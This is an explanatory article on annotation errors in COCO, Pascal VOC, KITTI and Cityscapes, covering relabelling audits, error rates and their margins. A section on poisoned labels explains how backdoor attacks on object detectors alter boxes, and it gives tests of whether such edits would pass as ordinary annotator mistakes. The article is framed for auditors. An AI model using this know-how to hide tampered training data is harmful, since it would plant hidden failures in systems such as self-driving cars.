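# Annotation errors in COCO, Pascal VOC and driving datasets, and whether they can hide poisoned labels

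## What is an annotation error, and how could one hide a poisoned label?

Object detection is the task of finding every object of certain kinds in an image and marking where each one is. It requires more than image classification, in which a program only decides whether the picture contains, say, a car. Self-driving cars, surveillance systems and traffic monitoring all depend on object detection. Programs called object detectors learn the task from photographs that people have marked up by hand, and people make mistakes when they mark up hundreds of thousands of photographs.

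Those mistakes matter because the detector learns from them. They also raise a security concern, because a saboteur could tamper with the markings before training and might hope that anyone who noticed would take it for an annotator's honest mistake.

### What a detector learns from

An object detection dataset consists of images and a list of annotations for each image. Each annotation describes one object with a class name, such as "car", and a bounding box, which *Can We Trust Bounding Box Annotations for Object Detection* (2022) defines as the smallest rectangle that fully contains the object. Four numbers specify the box, for example the coordinates of its top-left and bottom-right corners. A photograph of a street with eleven cars should therefore have eleven car annotations. An annotation normally doesn't record who drew the box or how sure they were.

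During training, the detector proposes boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The training software compares these proposals with the annotations and adjusts the detector to make them agree better. Where the annotations have no box, the software treats the area as background and penalizes any proposal there. If a person appears in the image but nobody drew a box around them, the detector becomes slightly less likely to report people who look similar. Researchers also test finished detectors by comparing their proposals with annotations, using images kept out of training, so a missing annotation can make a correct detection count as a false alarm.

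The usual measure of how well two boxes agree is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

Suppose an annotator has boxed a car with a rectangle 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and a detector proposes a rectangle of the same size that sits 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels. Together they cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000 pixels. The IoU is 4,000 / 6,000, or about 0.67. If the proposal also sits 20 pixels too low, the shared area shrinks to 80 × 30 = 2,400 pixels, the combined area grows to 7,600, and the IoU drops to about 0.32. A common threshold is 0.5, so only the first proposal would count as finding the car.

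The same pixel error lowers IoU more for small objects than for large ones, so an equally careful annotator will draw worse boxes around the small ones. Shifting a box five pixels sideways reduces IoU to about 0.90 for the car and to 0.33 for a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 20 high.

### Four public datasets

COCO (Common Objects in Context) is a collection of 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes in which crowd workers outlined about 2.5 million objects (Lin, Maire and colleagues, *Microsoft COCO*, 2014). Researchers use it to train general-purpose detectors and compare their results.

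Pascal VOC (Visual Object Classes) consists of photographs from Flickr, with boxes around objects from twenty classes such as bus, cat, sofa and person. It grew out of a yearly competition that ran from 2005 to 2012. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, already described it as the accepted benchmark for object detection.

KITTI contains images of roads in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, taken by cameras on a station wagon. Its *Object Detection Evaluation* page lists 7,481 training images and 7,518 test images. Academic groups that work on self-driving cars use KITTI, and they could still submit results to it in September 2026.

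Cityscapes contains images of inner-city streets in 50 cities, most of them German, with a label for nearly every pixel. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues built it for research on autonomous driving (*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, 2016). Researchers who need bounding boxes derive them from the pixel outlines.

All of these teams took care over their labels. For COCO, Lin and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker had to pass a training exercise for a category before outlining objects in it, and three to five others then judged each outline. For Pascal VOC, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues recall in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* that they had hoped to use Mechanical Turk for most of the work but could not get good enough boxes that way. They gave the job to trained annotators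 instead and had a second annotator check each image. Checking eventually took up about half of the annotators' time. For Cityscapes, Cordts and colleagues did the fine labelling in-house and averaged more than an hour and a half per image.

### Four ways to get a box wrong

Errors survive all the same, and they come in four kinds.

A missing box is an annotation error in which a visible object of a listed class has no box. For example, an annotator might box five of the six pedestrians in a street scene and overlook the sixth, who is half hidden behind a parked van.

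A spurious box is a box drawn where there is no object of a listed class. For example, an annotator might mistake a coat hanging in a dim hallway for a person and draw a box labeled "person" around it.

A wrong-class error is a correctly drawn box with the wrong class name. KITTI has separate classes for cars and vans, so labeling a tight box around a delivery van "car" is an error there, though few people would call it one in conversation.

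A loose box has the right name and overlaps its object but fits it badly. For example, a box around a dog might include half the sofa or cut off the tail.

Researchers who look for such errors divide them in much the same way but use different names. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) calls the four kinds drops, spawns, flips and shifts. *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022) calls them missing, spurious, mislabeled and mislocated boxes.

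Whether something is an error depends on the dataset's own rules. A fox in a Pascal VOC photograph needs no box, because fox is not one of the twenty classes. COCO allows a single annotation, called a crowd region, to cover a group of objects, so forty spectators in a stand may correctly share one. KITTI has "don't care" regions, where annotators deliberately left objects unlabelled. Someone who counted people and boxes without knowing these rules would report many missing boxes in COCO and KITTI, and the datasets' creators could reasonably reply that these are not errors.

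The kinds of error also overlap. The rectangle from the earlier example, which reached an IoU of only 0.32 with the car, could be called a loose box around the car or a spurious box on the road next to a car that has no box. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) relabelled images from all four datasets to find the original errors. It sorts them by chosen IoU values, but acknowledges that no single threshold perfectly separates missing boxes from badly placed ones. Any error count an auditor uses therefore depends on how the errors were defined.

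### Poisoned labels

Poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what the trained model does. In the kind that concerns detectors most, the attacker also adds a trigger to the altered images, which is a visual feature, such as a small pattern, that the model learns to react to. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker alters. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack meant to produce a detector that performs normally on ordinary images and makes errors only when the trigger is in view, for instance by failing to report a person next to it. Since a test on ordinary photographs is unlikely to expose such a detector, the training data is one of the few places where an auditor could hope to catch the problem early. The attack changes the annotations as well as the pixels, and a label auditor checks the annotations.

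An attacker editing a list of boxes can only delete a box, add one, change a box's class name, or change the four numbers that give its position and size. Each of these edits matches a kind of mistake that annotators ordinarily make.

| Deliberate change | Mistake it resembles | The innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a box | Missing box | The annotator overlooked the object |
| Inserting a box | Spurious box | The annotator took something else for the object |
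| Relabelling a box | Wrong class | The annotator confused two classes |
| Resizing a box | Loose box | The annotator drew in a hurry |

The attacks that Chan and colleagues describe insert, relabel or delete boxes, but none works by resizing a real object's box. Resizing still belongs in the table because an auditor shouldn't assume that every attacker will copy a published attack.

To test software that looks for label errors, researchers need a dataset whose errors they know, and the easiest way to get one is to add errors on purpose. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* removes some boxes, changes the class of others, shifts others, and moves others into images where they do not belong. A single setting controls how frequent the errors are. These are the same edits as in the table, made for an honest purpose. An auditor who saw one such entry on its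 own could not tell whether a tired annotator, a researcher or a saboteur had made it.

Simulated errors, annotators' mistakes and poisoned labels differ in which boxes are affected. A researcher simulating errors picks boxes at random. Annotators make mistakes on objects that are hard to see or easy to confuse. An attacker wants to teach the detector something specific, so only some boxes are worth changing.

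Unlike the other three edits, deleting a box leaves no entry for an auditor to check against the image. Reviewing every existing box won't reveal the deletion, so the auditor has to search the images for objects that should have a box but don't.

### Three tests of cover

Cover here means the degree to which an auditor cannot tell deliberate label changes from ordinary mistakes. A single altered box nearly always has cover, for the reason just given. It is harder to tell whether a set of changes large and consistent enough to affect the detector has cover, and that question breaks down into three tests.

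The count test checks whether the number of changes fits within the background error rate, which is the share of annotations that are wrong through ordinary mistakes before any tampering. If one box in ten is already wrong, a few more are unlikely to surprise an auditor, but if only one in a thousand is wrong, a few hundred more may stand out. Each kind of error has to be compared separately. A dataset could have thousands of missing boxes but hardly any wrong class names, in which case its high overall error rate could hide deletions but almost no relabelling.

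A poisoning rate counts images and a background error rate counts annotations, so the two can't be compared directly. In a dataset of 1,000 images with eight boxes each, close to the average of 7.7 objects per image that Lin and colleagues give for COCO, an attacker who alters ten images has a poisoning rate of 1 per cent. If he deletes one box in each, he changes 10 of the 8,000 boxes, or about 0.13 per cent. If he relabels every box in those ten images, he changes 80, or 1 per cent. The number of altered annotations an auditor has to explain can therefore differ eightfold at the same poisoning rate.

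Even a few changes can look wrong, so the likeness test checks whether the changed boxes resemble ordinary mistakes. This depends partly on each box. An annotator could easily overlook a pedestrian who is tiny and half hidden, but there is little or no innocent explanation for missing one who is large, well lit and in the middle of the road. It also depends on the pattern across boxes. Twenty cars labeled "person" would look suspicious even if each one alone would not.

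But a pattern of errors alone is weak evidence of poisoning. In their retrospective on Pascal VOC, Everingham and colleagues report that they often found patterns of errors from new annotators who did not yet know the guidelines well. A new annotator who misunderstands the difference between a bus and a coach can produce a cluster of identical mistakes without any bad intent. So the auditor has to ask which patterns honest annotators produce, and whether an attack would produce a different one.

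The correction test is whether routine correction would remove the changes, whatever the intent behind them. Teams that clean datasets often use a label-error detector, software that ranks annotations, or places without one, by how likely they are to be mistakes. Each kind of error then has a standard repair. In *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026), for example, the software removes a spurious box, gives a wrongly named box the class that an object detector predicts with most confidence, refits a loose box to the detector's prediction, and adds a box where the detector is very confident and the annotations have none. In a tampered dataset, the same four repairs would undo an insertion, a relabelling, a resizing and a deletion, even if nobody suspected an attack, provided that the software flags the right places. The result depends heavily on the object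 detector, since the predictions of one trained on the tampered labels may match those labels.

An attack can pass some of these tests and fail others. Poisoned labels that resemble honest mistakes in both number and appearance would not help an attacker if the next clean-up corrected them along with everything else. A crude attack that any careful reviewer would spot might still reach the finished detector if nobody reviewed the data.

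## How do researchers measure how many boxes are wrong?

An auditor needs the background error rate to apply the count test. The annotation file alone can't provide it, so someone has to look at the images again. Researchers have done this in four ways, which differ a lot in cost and in the errors they can find.

### Four ways to audit a dataset

The most thorough method is re-annotation. A new team labels the same images, usually under stricter rules, and the researchers compare the two sets of labels. This can expose all four kinds of error, but it is expensive. For their 2026 study of COCO, Pascal VOC, KITTI and Cityscapes, Penquitt and colleagues paid for 5,000 hours of annotators' time at €4.50 an hour. That was not enough to cover COCO's roughly 118,000 training images, so they relabelled 5,000 others that COCO sets aside for testing. To save effort on the Cityscapes training images,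 they showed annotators the original boxes and asked them only to add missing ones, so nobody checked those images for spurious boxes.

Re-annotation also misses any object that both teams overlook. And where the new team follows different rules from the old one, the two sets of boxes can differ without either being wrong. This is a problem for COCO and KITTI because Penquitt and colleagues had no explicit labelling policy for either dataset and wrote their own after studying the existing boxes.

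Having experts review a random sample and extrapolating from it takes less work. A random sample of boxes can reveal wrong class names, badly fitting boxes and boxes around nothing, but to find missing boxes the experts have to sample whole images and search them. Both kinds of sample measure common errors fairly well but rare ones poorly. For example, if someone has relabelled ten boxes out of 8,000, a random sample of 200 boxes would miss all ten about 78 per cent of the time.

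Researchers can also let a label-error detector flag suspicious places and have people check only those. This measures precision, the share of flagged cases that turn out to be real errors, but not the error rate of the dataset. If people confirm 400 of 1,000 flagged cases, precision is 40 per cent, but the dataset might contain 400 errors or 4,000, depending on how many the detector missed. Precision also depends on how far down the detector's list people check. Penquitt and colleagues calculated that if people checked every prediction on COCO that lacked a matching box, about 2 per cent would be real errors, compared with 38 per cent if they checked only the more confident predictions on the same images.

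Flagged cases therefore give only a minimum count. Some kinds of error are also more likely to go unflagged than others. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) found that two object detectors rarely predicted small pedestrians in KITTI, and attributed this to the small number of small objects in the training data. If the original annotators skipped small pedestrians, a detector trained on their boxes will tend to miss them too.

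The last approach is to have several people label the same images independently and measure how much they agree. *Label Convergence* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2024) requires at least two annotators per image, preferably following the same guideline. COCO has no such measure, but LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 classes, has 5,000 images that annotators labelled twice. The paper compared the two sets of labels using a modified version of the score that ranks detectors, and found agreement of between 63 and 68 out of 100. The best detectors at the time already scored near the top of that range. The paper also lists a kind of disagreement missing from the usual four kinds, in which one annotator draws a single box around two overlapping objects and another draws two boxes.

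Krippendorff's alpha is a common measure of agreement between annotators. It is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected from chance, so if annotators disagree a quarter as much as chance would predict, alpha is 0.75. *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations with Krippendorff Alpha* (2019) adapts it to bounding boxes, including missed ones, and gives 0.67 as the usual benchmark for good agreement and 0.8 for very good. It also suggests calculating alpha with and without each annotator. If alpha rises when one person's labels are left out, that person disagrees with the others more than they disagree with each other. This could help find a rogue annotator, but only in a dataset that records who made each annotation, which LVIS doesn't.

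One weakness of agreement scores as error counts is that they usually rely on an IoU threshold, so two boxes that barely pass it count the same as two identical boxes. *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport* (Prokhorov and Kalinin, 2026) proposes a graded score instead. It pairs the boxes in the way that gives the lowest total penalty, where each pair's penalty grows with the distance between its boxes and each unpaired box adds a fixed penalty.

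The other weakness is that annotators can disagree without either being wrong. Prokhorov and Kalinin use a collection of photographs of faces with acne that has two sets of labels. One has 18,983 boxes on 1,457 images, and the other has 32,443 boxes on 1,204 images, about twice as many per image. The second group of experts had been told to mark more spots. Annotators can also agree on a wrong label, for example if both mistake a coach for a bus.

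### Points, boxes and votes

Most of the relevant error counts for COCO, Pascal VOC, KITTI and Cityscapes come from the 2026 re-annotation by Penquitt and colleagues. They split the work into small questions that a paid annotator could answer in seconds.

1. For each image and each class, three annotators in turn put a point on every object of that class. Each of them sees the earlier points and adds what is missing. They have instructions to mark doubtful objects too, because others will check those later.
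2. An annotator sees one point and draws a tight box around the object. A second annotator checks the box and corrects it if necessary. Experts then search images for objects that still have no box.
3. At least 11 annotators see the box together with a proposed class, for example "car". They confirm it, pick another class, or answer "can't solve". Their votes form the soft label, so nine votes for "van" and two for "car" give probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. Many boxes get a second round of votes, and ambiguous ones can get a third.
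4. Experts remove duplicates. One car may have two boxes because one annotator marked it as a car and another as a van. The experts go through overlapping pairs, starting with the highest IoU, keep the better box and pool the votes. They stop when duplicates have become rare.

An object enters the reference annotations if a single class has a probability above 0.5. Anything more disputed than that stays out.

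### When a difference counts as an error

Software then pairs new boxes with original ones, taking the pairs with the highest IoU first and using each box at most once. A pair needs an IoU of at least 0.5. The outcome for each new box depends on its overlap with the original boxes:

| Overlap with an original box | Class names | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| IoU up to 0.1 | any | Missing box |
| IoU from 0.1 to 0.5, no pair found | any | Loose box |
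| IoU from 0.5 to 0.7 | any | No error |
| IoU above 0.7 | different | Wrong class |
| IoU above 0.7 | same | No error |

These rules are lenient towards the original annotators. The rectangle that sat 20 pixels too far to the right of a car, with an IoU of 0.67, would pass as correct even if it were labelled "truck". The rules can also misclassify errors. If a pedestrian without a box stands close to one with a box, the new box drawn for the first may overlap the neighbour's by more than 0.1, and the software will report a loose box instead of a missing person.

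Spurious boxes don't appear in the table because the comparison starts from the new boxes. To look for spurious boxes, Penquitt and colleagues had to judge by eye each original box that had no new counterpart.

They report their counts in two settings. The broader one includes objects of any size whose class has a probability of at least 0.5. The stricter one includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall with a probability of at least 0.8, which requires nine of the 11 voters to agree. COCO has about one-sixth as many missing boxes under the stricter setting. Neither setting gives the correct count, because the broader one includes many objects that an annotator could reasonably have left out, and the stricter one ignores small objects, where most of the mistakes are.

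### Missing pedestrians in KITTI

The 2025 KITTI study shows how much such settings matter. Penquitt and colleagues relabelled only the pedestrian class, in 1,497 images that originally had 896 pedestrian boxes. They collected one set of boxes that annotators drew directly and another that started from points, then merged the sets and removed duplicates by hand.

Voters answered two questions about each box: whether it contained a real human, and what that person was doing. The second question was necessary because KITTI has separate classes for cyclists and sitting people. The researchers multiplied the shares of votes from the two questions to get the probability that the box contained a pedestrian. If 10 of 11 voters see a human and 9 of 11 say that the person is standing, walking or running, the probability is 0.91 × 0.82, or about 0.74. That pedestrian counts at a threshold of 0.5 but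 not at 0.8.

The matching rules differ slightly from those used in 2026. A pedestrian counts as missing if the new box overlaps no original box, and an original box counts as loose if the two overlap with an IoU below 0.5. The researchers then varied the minimum height, the vote threshold, and whether to include KITTI's "don't care" regions.

The false-negative rate is the share of pedestrians that the original annotations fail to capture. It equals the number of missing and loose boxes divided by that number plus the 896 original boxes. With everything included, 683 pedestrians are missing and 179 have loose boxes, so the rate is 862 / (862 + 896), or 49 per cent. The table applies the same formula to every combination of settings.

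| Pedestrians included | Missing / loose at 0.5 | Rate | Missing / loose at 0.8 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, any height | 683 / 179 | 49% | 272 / 115 | 30% |
| Whole image, at least 25 pixels | 454 / 162 | 41% | 218 / 112 | 27% |
| Whole image, at least 40 pixels | 157 / 118 | 23% | 83 / 89 | 16% |
| Outside "don't care", any height | 341 / 173 | 36% | 121 / 112 | 21% |
| Outside "don't care", at least 25 pixels | 228 / 156 | 30% | 97 / 109 | 19% |
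| Outside "don't care", at least 40 pixels | 91 / 114 | 19% | 42 / 87 | 13% |

Penquitt and colleagues report 42 to 683 missing pedestrians and a rate of 18 to 49 per cent, but the two lower figures come from different rows of their table. The 18 per cent is for pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall (206 / 1,102, rounded down). The 42 missing pedestrians are from the 40-pixel row, where the rate is 13 per cent.

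The 25-pixel row outside the "don't care" regions seems the fairest way to judge the original annotators, because KITTI's labelling guidelines set that minimum height and the annotators skipped those regions deliberately. In that row, between a fifth and a third of pedestrians are still missing or badly boxed. An engineer who wants to know how many people a car might fail to detect could reasonably prefer the top row.

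The settings also change which kind of error looks most common. Missing boxes outnumber loose ones by almost four to one in the top row, but loose boxes outnumber missing ones by two to one in the bottom row. Leaving out the "don't care" regions halves the number of missing pedestrians of any height at the 0.5 threshold, but barely affects the number of loose boxes. An auditor who wants to know whether a few hundred deletions would stand out therefore has to choose the settings before looking up an error rate.

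### Denominators and margins of error

The 683 missing pedestrians equal 76 per cent of the 896 original boxes, but 43 per cent of the combined total of 1,579. Only the first percentage can exceed 100, which happens if annotators missed more objects than they boxed. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) divide by original boxes when they compare the two sets of labels, and by all visible objects when experts review a sample. The original boxes are the better denominator for comparing errors with an attacker's edits, because those are the boxes the attacker has to work with.

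The formula for the KITTI rate is a compromise because its denominator can count the same pedestrian twice. A loose box is one of the 896 boxes, and the pedestrian inside it is also one of the 862 failures. The denominator also includes some boxes that contain no pedestrian, and the researchers reported 85 of these false positives.

Estimates from samples need a margin of error as well. In 2026 an expert looked at 200 randomly chosen COCO boxes and found six with a definitely wrong class name, which is 3 per cent. But a different 200 boxes might have contained three such errors, or ten. The researchers used the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions that still works well when the count is close to zero. It gives a range of 1.4 to 6.4 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. They report this as 3.9 ± 2.5, where 3.9 is the middle of the range, not the share the expert found.

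The margins for missing boxes are much narrower, between 0.6 and 1.7 percentage points, because the experts reviewed 500 or 600 images per dataset with thousands of objects in them. These margins are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that each object was drawn separately at random. The experts drew whole images, and an annotator who gave up on one crowded shelf may account for thirty missing books. Such margins also don't account for the experts' own oversights.

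Soft labels are also estimates from a small sample. Nine votes out of 11 give a probability of 0.82, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.52 to 0.95. Another 11 annotators could easily put that object below the 0.8 threshold.

### Mistakes in the new labels

People who see a proposed class tend to accept it. Because most cases are clear, annotators get used to confirming and may keep doing so when a case is doubtful. To measure this, Penquitt and colleagues took 1,000 objects from each dataset or, for COCO, from each of its groups of classes. They had 11 people name the objects without seeing a proposed class, which took about twice as long per answer.

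The size of the effect varied between datasets. For COCO's kitchen objects, the proposed class received 90 per cent of the votes when annotators could see the proposal and 73 per cent when they couldn't. KITTI showed no such bias. The researchers corrected for the bias afterwards, in some cases by scaling down the proposed class's share of the votes and recalculating all the shares. With a factor of 0.5, for example, a share of 0.90 becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. For kitchen objects, the correction lowered the average to 81 per cent, which removes only a little more than half of the bias. The remaining bias can push a doubtful spoon over the threshold, and the spoon then counts as a missing box if the original annotator left it out.

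The reference annotations also have gaps. Experts searched the sampled images and found that the new labels still lacked between 4 and 12 per cent of visible objects, depending on the dataset, which is at most half the original rate. The KITTI pedestrian labels did better in a similar check, which found two missing pedestrians and 377 boxed ones in 200 images. One class is easier to search for than seven, and the 2025 team had collected its boxes twice.

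These gaps matter most for spurious boxes, which are boxes around nothing. An automatic comparison flags an original box as spurious if it has no counterpart in the new labels, but the new annotators may have missed the object. When Penquitt and colleagues checked the flagged boxes by hand, they accepted more than half of them as real objects in every dataset, and over 90 per cent in Pascal VOC.

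In the 2025 study, Penquitt and colleagues tested a version of relabelling in which annotators were asked only whether the object was a pedestrian. It introduced several hundred errors, and they concluded that low-quality relabelling adds more errors than it removes.

The case for trusting the new labels over the original ones is weakest for class names. In the 2026 checks, experts found that between 2.0 and 3.5 per cent of the new class names were clearly wrong, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.5 to 3.0 per cent of the original ones. The difference is within the margin of error, and the experts judged the two sets by somewhat different procedures. But the results give an auditor no reason to assume that the new name is right when the two disagree.

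## How many boxes are missing, wrong or loose in COCO?

For every 100 boxes in COCO, the original annotators missed about 15 or about 44 objects, depending on who counted. Both figures come from the 2026 relabelling by Penquitt and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from how the figures were calculated, and part from how the original annotators treated images with many objects of the same kind.

### How workers labelled COCO

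Lin and colleagues divided the labelling into separate tasks, and each task left room for its own mistakes.

In the first step, eight workers looked at each image and dragged an icon onto one object of every class they saw. A class counted as present if at least one worker marked it. Lin and colleagues estimated that this found more than 99 per cent of the classes in the images. They reasoned that if each worker has at least a 50 per cent chance of noticing something, all eight will miss it at most 0.5⁸ of the time, or about 0.4 per cent. But if each worker has only a 10 per cent chance of noticing a half-hidden spoon, all eight will miss it 43 per cent of the time, and when they do, nobody looks for spoons in that image again. The 99 per cent is also the share of classes found, not the share of objects, so marking one book on a full shelf counted as finding the class.

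Eight workers then clicked on the objects of each class, with a limit of ten clicks per worker. The total might exceed ten because different workers could click on different objects, but no worker was responsible for finding every book in a photograph of forty.

Next, a single worker traced the outline of each object, which took about 80 seconds on average. COCO's bounding boxes are computed from these outlines, so a bad outline produces a bad box. A misplaced corner makes the box too large, and a missed leg makes it too short. Other workers checked the outlines in grids of 64, which included four known to be bad, and had to spot at least three of those four. If one worker rejected an outline, two more people reviewed it, and it was kept if four of the five approved. Lin and colleagues also discarded all the outlines of workers who repeatedly did poor work. These checks could catch bad outlines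 but not missing objects, because the grids showed only objects that someone had outlined.

Once workers had outlined 10 to 15 objects of one class in an image, they marked the rest as a single crowd region. Detections there do not affect a detector's COCO score.

*Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024), which presents a corrected edition of COCO called COCO-ReM, describes errors that this process left behind, based on a review of thousands of outlines. In some images workers outlined only some of the apples or donuts, and in others one outline covers several bananas or dogs. Workers also handled each class separately, and nobody compared the classes afterwards. As a result, the 5,000 validation images, which COCO sets aside for testing detectors, contain 410 pairs of outlines with an IoU above 0.8. Many of these pairs mark one object under two names. For example, an armchair may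 be labelled both "chair" and "couch", and a calf both "cow" and "sheep".

### What the relabelling found

Penquitt and colleagues relabelled the same 5,000 images, increasing the number of boxes by 40 per cent, from 36,781 to 51,487. The table shows how many errors they counted under their broader and stricter settings. All percentages are relative to the number of original boxes.

| Kind of error | Any height, probability at least 0.5 | At least 40 pixels tall, probability at least 0.8 |
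|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 16,219 (44.1%) | 2,685 (7.3%) |
| Loose box | 7,736 (21.0%) | 3,497 (9.5%) |
| Wrong class | 254 (0.7%) | 98 (0.3%) |

The stricter setting has far fewer missing boxes mainly because it leaves out small objects. The height limit alone would cut the number to 3,182, and the higher vote threshold alone only to 11,855. The 7.3 per cent also understates the rate for larger objects, because it divides the number of missing large objects by the number of original boxes of every size.

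### Carrots, books and televisions

The new boxes are very unevenly spread across COCO's 80 classes.

| Class | Original boxes | New boxes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot | 371 | 2,039 | +450% |
| Apple | 239 | 1,186 | +396% |
| Book | 1,161 | 3,218 | +177% |
| Chair | 1,791 | 2,892 | +61% |
| Person | 11,004 | 16,667 | +51% |
| Car | 1,932 | 2,404 | +24% |
| Bus | 285 | 294 | +3% |
| Truck | 415 | 330 | −20% |
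| Bowl | 626 | 459 | −27% |
| TV | 288 | 172 | −40% |
| Hot dog | 127 | 54 | −57% |

People, books, carrots, chairs and apples account for 78 per cent of the net increase. The other 75 classes together grew by only 15 per cent. All five often appear in crowds, rows or heaps, where COCO's workers were supposed to stop outlining after 10 to 15 objects.

Penquitt and colleagues attribute a "substantial proportion" of the missing boxes to crowd regions, but don't say how large it is. COCO's rules allowed a worker to outline a dozen carrots and paint over the rest of the heap, so leaving out those boxes was not a mistake. For KITTI, the team counted errors both with and without the regions that the original annotators had skipped on purpose. They published no such split for COCO, so readers can't tell how much of the 44 per cent breaks COCO's own rules.

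Thirty classes have fewer boxes than before, and wrong class names can explain only a small part of the drop. These classes lost 1,184 boxes, while the comparison found just 254 wrong class names in the whole dataset. Most of the lost boxes probably disappeared because the new annotators overlooked the object or could not agree on what it was. Of the 56,067 boxes they drew, 4,580 never got a majority for any COCO class.

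Some of that disagreement may come from the names of the classes. COCO includes all of Pascal VOC's classes, but it shortens the name "tv monitor" to "tv". When Penquitt and colleagues relabelled Pascal VOC, that class shrank by about 3 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in COCO. The new annotators may have decided that a computer monitor is not a TV. Bowls could have a similar problem. Lin and colleagues left plates out of the released classes because people confused them with bowls, so a new annotator who saw a plate where the original worker had seen a bowl had no class to put it in. A drop of 27 or 40 per cent therefore shows how far two groups of annotators can differ over the same word, rather than an error rate.

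### Why experts found fewer missing objects

Penquitt and colleagues also had experts search 600 randomly chosen COCO images for objects without a box. They counted 4,666 visible objects, of which 13.1 per cent (± 1 percentage point) had no box in the original annotations.

The experts' figure is a share of all visible objects, while the 44.1 per cent is relative to the existing boxes. As a share of all visible objects, the 16,219 missing boxes are 31 per cent of the total of 53,000. The experts found 15 missing objects per 100 existing boxes. On either measure, the comparison gives more than twice the experts' rate of missing boxes.

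The paper doesn't explain the rest of the gap, but the experts seem to have counted far fewer objects than the annotators boxed in similar images. A random sample of 600 images should contain about 12 per cent of all boxes, which is 4,400 original boxes and 6,200 new ones. The experts' figures imply that about 4,050 of the objects they counted had an original box, which is close to the expected number, but only about 4,380 had a new box, some 1,800 fewer than expected.

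They may have been less thorough with heaps of carrots and shelves of books than annotators whose only task was to put a point on every carrot. The lower rate may also be partly due to chance, because a few very crowded images could hold many of the additional boxes, and the sample may have included few of those images. Judgement matters too. When seven members of Lin and colleagues' team named the classes in some images, they often disagreed about whether an object was there.

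The better estimate of how often COCO's workers overlooked a fairly distinct object is probably 15 per 100 boxes. Even that may be too high by COCO's own rules, since the experts were asked to consider every visible object and nothing indicates that they left out crowd regions.

### Loose boxes

The 21 per cent for loose boxes is based on a count of new boxes that only partly overlap an original one. Several new boxes can overlap the same original, so the figure does not mean that one in five original boxes fits badly.

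Suppose a COCO worker drew one outline around a bunch of six bananas, and the new annotators give each banana its own box. Each new box covers about a sixth of the old one, so the IoU is about 0.17 and the software counts six loose boxes, although the original worker made only one mistake. With twenty bananas, the IoU is about 0.05, and the software counts twenty missing boxes instead.

Such cases seem fairly common, judging by the published totals. About 27,500 of the 51,487 new boxes are neither missing nor loose, so roughly that many original boxes have a good match and about 9,200 do not. According to Penquitt and colleagues, 3,057 original boxes have no counterpart at all in the new labels, which leaves about 6,200 for the 7,736 loose boxes. Some originals therefore seem to account for more than one loose box. Other loose boxes may belong to overlooked objects that overlap a neighbour's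 box.

COCO-ReM offers some evidence that most original outlines were roughly right. Its creators redrew the outlines with the Segment Anything Model, a program that outlines an object when a user points to it or draws a box around it. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* reports that the median IoU between the old and new outlines was only slightly below 1. This evidence is limited because the old outlines were used to guide the program, so the new ones were likely to be similar. However, people also checked every new outline in the validation images by eye, and only about 900, or 2.4 per cent, needed correcting by hand.

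### Wrong names and boxes around nothing

The comparison found 254 wrong class names, or 0.7 per cent of the original boxes, whereas the expert found them in 3 per cent of a sample of 200 boxes. The lower end of the sample's margin of error is 1.4 per cent, twice the comparison's figure, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Penquitt and colleagues don't discuss the difference, but it has several plausible explanations.

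The comparison counts a wrong name only if the two boxes have an IoU above 0.7 and the new annotators agree on a different class, so it can miss a car labelled "truck" if the original box is badly drawn. It can also miss objects with two names. If an armchair has one box as a "chair" and another as a "couch", the single new box will match whichever fits better. If that is the "chair", the "couch" is left without a match and doesn't count as a wrong name. An expert checking a random sample that included the "couch" might well call it wrong. The COCO-ReM team found 410 pairs of near-identical outlines, equal to 1.1 per cent of all original boxes, so cases like this could explain a fair part of the difference.

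The expert may also have counted some boxes as having the wrong class when no class would be correct. Penquitt and colleagues show one example, a "person" box that the expert could not assign to any class. It is near a woman with an umbrella who already has her own box, so the error is closer to a spurious box than to a wrong class.

To count spurious boxes, Penquitt and colleagues reviewed by hand the 3,057 original boxes without a counterpart. They accepted 2,037 as real objects that the new annotators had missed and rejected 1,020, or 2.8 per cent of all original boxes. Some of the rejected boxes are coarse boxes around something that is really there. Some of the accepted boxes are doubtful, because five annotators voted on the class of each and 484 got no majority for any COCO class. If those count as errors too, the share rises to 4.1 per cent.

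The remaining 1,553 boxes went back into the new labels, bringing the total to 53,040. This reduced the share of visible objects missing from the new labels from 6.1 to 3.6 per cent, so the original workers had found many objects that the later annotators overlooked.

### Earlier attempts to correct COCO

COCO-ReM covers the same 5,000 validation images but has only 40,689 objects, 11 per cent more than the original. The difference comes from how its creators looked for missing objects. They started with LVIS, which labels COCO's photographs using a much longer list of classes. Where LVIS had more objects of a class in an image than COCO did, they replaced COCO's outlines for that class with LVIS's. They then ran detectors trained on LVIS, inspected 2,500 of the most confident predictions, and kept 1,056.

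This method takes little effort, but it can only find objects that LVIS annotators or the detectors had already found. LVIS annotators also checked only some of the classes in each image, so a spoon with no label could easily stay that way. The last 100 or so outlines that covered several objects were marked as crowd regions instead of being split up. The 11 per cent is probably a low estimate of what a full search would add.

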